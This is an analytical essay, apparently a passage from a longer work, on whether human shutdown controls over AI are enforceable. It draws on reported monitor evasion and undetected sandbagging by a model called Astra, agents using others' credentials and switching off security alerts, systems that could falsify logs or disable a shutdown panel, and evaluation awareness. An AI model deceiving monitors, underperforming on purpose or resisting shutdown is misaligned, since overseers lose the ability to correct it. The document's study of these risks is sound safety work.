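
OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day GPT-6 Astra came out in September, states that Astra's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast reports that one measure of that control rose from 16.1 to 60.9 per cent. When testers pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes went undetected in sabotage tasks too.

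OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of messages concealed within innocent-looking reasoning, and in its alignment tests Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. The findings are therefore not evidence that Astra has hidden an intention to resist shutdown, but they do mean that people can conclude less from finding nothing. Suppose that a system recognises every drill and mentions this one time in five. It would stay silent through twenty drills only about 1 per cent of the time, so the officials could take silence as a good sign. If it mentioned recognition only one time in a hundred, it would stay silent through all twenty 82 per cent of the time, and its silence would be almost no reassurance.

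The trend away from readable reasoning may continue for commercial reasons. Astra's architecture repeats some of its internal processing, so it can do more of its work without producing text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were more alarmed by the precedent than by Astra itself, because they expected other companies to adopt the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, made this point to OpenAI's chief scientist and urged him to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

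### Trust and capture

Suppose the officials do have a complete and accurate history of their panel, and it shows that nobody has used the panel outside a drill in ten years. They may have had no reason to, or the system may have kept them from learning of one. Clark, who argued that a system's care for people's welfare need not protect their switch, calls the first case trust and the second capture. With trust, people are still fully able to intervene and see the system accurately, and what they see makes them less inclined to stop it.

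Trust and capture look the same from outside, so Clark proposes a test based on a causal diagram. The system's conduct affects the officials' observation, which is the account they receive of that conduct. The officials then make a decision about the keys, and that decision affects how fully the system achieves its goal. The system may also be able to change the observation directly, without changing its conduct.

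Even an honest system influences the officials' decision, because they leave it running after seeing it work properly, so influence alone doesn't separate the two cases. Clark asks what would happen if the system's account of its conduct were kept truthful. If the system's best plan would then achieve as much as before, it influences the officials only through what it really does, and their reluctance to stop it is trust. If the system could do better by choosing its account independently of its conduct, it has an incentive for capture. For example, suppose the system expects to achieve 90 per cent of its goal when the officials read accurate logs, and 96 per cent when it can write the logs itself. It then stands to gain six percentage points by misleading them.

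Clark acknowledges that the diagram assumes a direct route and doesn't prove that one exists. It can reveal an incentive, but not whether a particular system acts on it. The officials would have to find out separately whether their system can write to the logs and whether it would benefit from doing so. Even then, their findings would bear only on why the switch has stayed unused. The officials might have excellent grounds for trusting the system, but their control would still be merely permitted if the system could disable the panel whenever it chose.

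The test also fails once people can no longer judge the system's conduct, and Clark admits that it "degrades exactly where it is most needed". Suppose the system redesigns the hospitals' network and gives the officials a truthful 40,000-page record that none of them can evaluate. They do not use their keys. By Clark's criterion this counts as capture, even though the system has deceived nobody, because the officials could not make an informed choice.

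"Blind reliance" seems a more accurate term here than "capture", since Clark defines capture by something the system does to people, and this system has only become more capable than the officials. Captured officials would need to cut the direct route to their logs, but officials who rely on the system blindly already have accurate logs and need help understanding them. Expert inspectors could give that help for as long as they could follow the work.

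### Powers that nobody exercises

Philosophers have argued for decades about powers that someone holds but never uses. Harry Frankfurt published the best-known example in 1969. Jones decides to do something and does it, unaware that Black was ready to make him do it if he showed any sign of deciding otherwise. Jones shows no such sign, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for his act even though he couldn't have avoided it, because Black played no part in bringing it about.

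Clark argues that a shutdown control nobody uses can still matter, even if Black's unused power makes no difference. He puts people in the position of the idle intervener, who would stop the system if it went wrong but never does. For Clark, what matters is why they never intervene. The control has done its job if the officials leave their keys alone for their own reasons, but if the system arranged for them to do so, the control is gone even though the panel is still on the wall.

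The comparison is more troubling when the system takes Black's place. The officials study the evidence, decide for good reasons of their own to let the system run, and never learn that it would have disabled the panel if they had reached for their keys. They weren't captured under Clark's definition, because nobody tampered with their reasons. On Frankfurt's view, they are fully responsible for leaving the system on, even though it would have stayed on whatever they had decided.

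John Martin Fischer, another philosopher of free will, describes a learner driving a car with dual controls. She steers right, as her instructor wants. Had she steered left, he would have taken over and turned the car right. Fischer says she guides the car but lacks the power to make it go elsewhere, and he thinks guiding it is enough for moral responsibility. The officials need the power she lacks, because they built the panel for cases where their goals and the system's conflict.

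The philosopher C. B. Martin raised a related puzzle in 1994. A wire is live if current would flow from it into a conductor that touched it. Martin imagined fitting a live wire with a device, the "electro-fink", that detects when a conductor touches the wire and instantly makes the wire dead. The wire is live while nothing touches it, yet it never gives anyone a shock. Philosophers now call a disposition finkish if it vanishes when its trigger occurs.

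A panel that the system would disable at the first serious attempt to use it is finkish in this sense, and drills would not reveal the problem because the system doesn't disable the panel during them. Whether such a panel gives the officials any power depends on what counts as a power. In 1997 David Lewis proposed, roughly, that a thing has a disposition if some property inside it would produce the right response, provided that the thing kept that property for long enough. By this standard the panel can still stop the system, because its relay would cut the electricity if the wiring stayed as it was. That is a sensible conclusion about the relay, but it shouldn't reassure the officials, because it assumes that the system won't interfere with the panel, which is what they are worried about.

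The officials' power to stop the system depends on more than the inside of the panel. Jennifer McKitrick argues that some dispositions depend on a thing's surroundings, and she discusses a key's power to open a particular door. The key loses that power when someone changes the lock, even though the key itself stays the same. A superior system is part of the surroundings of the officials' keys. If it would disable the panel at the first serious attempt, the officials can stop a system that has crashed or misunderstood them, but not one that resists. If it could disable the panel but never would, their keys will work, but this depends on the system as well as the wiring.

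Martin's device could also do the reverse, making a dead wire live whenever a conductor touched it. Suppose the officials' relay burned out years ago, and each time they have turned their keys since, the system has noticed and shut itself down. Every drill has succeeded, and the panel is a reliable way to ask the system to stop, though it can't force a shutdown. Another twenty drills wouldn't reveal this, but an electrician who tested the relay with the system switched off would quickly find the fault.

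### Evidence that could tell them apart

The electrician succeeds because her test doesn't involve the system's choices, and neither does an inspection showing that nothing connects the servers to the breaker. Such evidence holds even if the system can recognise tests, so proven limits on capability are the most direct grounds for calling a control enforceable.

But inspectors can rule out only the routes they have thought of, and a system may be able to reach more than people gave it access to. Infobae reports that OpenAI's auditing agents, which search for faults in its models, found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks and removing checks that stood in their way. Wiring diagrams also don't show whether a system could talk an official out of turning her key. To find out, testers have to ask it to try, and if it fails, it may have been unable to persuade her or it may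 have held back. Astra's undetected underperformance is a reason to take the second possibility seriously, even though testers had pushed the model to underperform.

Researchers can investigate whether a model is holding something back by measuring its internal activity and looking for patterns that correspond to what it is representing, whether or not it writes about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a pattern that distinguishes tests from real use in all six models it examined. hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*, summarises an Anthropic analysis in which, in about 29 per cent of transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic also reports that when its Mythos 5 model took reckless or destructive actions for a user, its internals indicated awareness that the actions were transgressive.

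Researchers can also alter these patterns. Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being in a test and repeated its behavioural checks. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a passage of the results that describes modest increases in some kinds of misconduct, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, and limited effects elsewhere. The officials could ask for the same test with their drills. If a system that had always stopped began to resist once engineers suppressed its recognition of drills, its clean record would lose its value as evidence.

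The absence of such a change would be less informative. Anthropic's suppression reduced what the model wrote about tests but had little effect on its unwritten awareness. The extra misconduct also has an innocent explanation, since the model may recognise misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training a model until the measurements look clean might just teach it to avoid detection. Nobody knows how often an inspection would miss a system that meant to resist. One way to find out is an auditing game, in which some researchers train a model with a hidden fault and others try to find it. Redwood Research notes that the auditors failed in one recent game.

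Even if the officials could read a system's aims perfectly, they would learn only whether it would permit a shutdown, not whether it could defeat one. Good aims also wouldn't guarantee that the control kept working. OpenAI described an agent that switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and it thought this included the monitoring notifications. The agent had disabled part of a tripwire, though nothing in the reported case suggests that it wanted to avoid notice.

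The remaining kind of evidence comes from testing a control against a system that researchers have trained to oppose it. This is the closest practical version of the counterfactual test. It also matters less whether the system recognizes the test, since it is supposed to resist. Companies have begun similar tests of monitors. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI, in an October publication, described testing its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable them.

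A trial of this kind can be far more informative than a drill. Suppose again that the officials begin at even odds, and that their system would defeat the panel half the time if it opposed it. If the panel held in five trials against an equally able opponent, the probability that the control was only permitted would fall to 3 per cent. But the trained opponent might be less dangerous than the real one. If its training was clumsy, or it had only an afternoon to plan while the real system would have months, it might succeed only one time in twenty. The same five trials would then leave the probability at 44 per cent, and the officials might not know which figure applied. A capable system that already had aims of its own could also go along with the training and lose on purpose.

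The more realistic the trial is, the more dangerous it is, because researchers would be giving a capable system both a motive to escape shutdown and the access it would need. If the system succeeded, the control they were testing could no longer stop it. They would therefore need a second control that they already had good reason to think was enforceable, such as a hand-operated breaker in a building with no connection to the outside.
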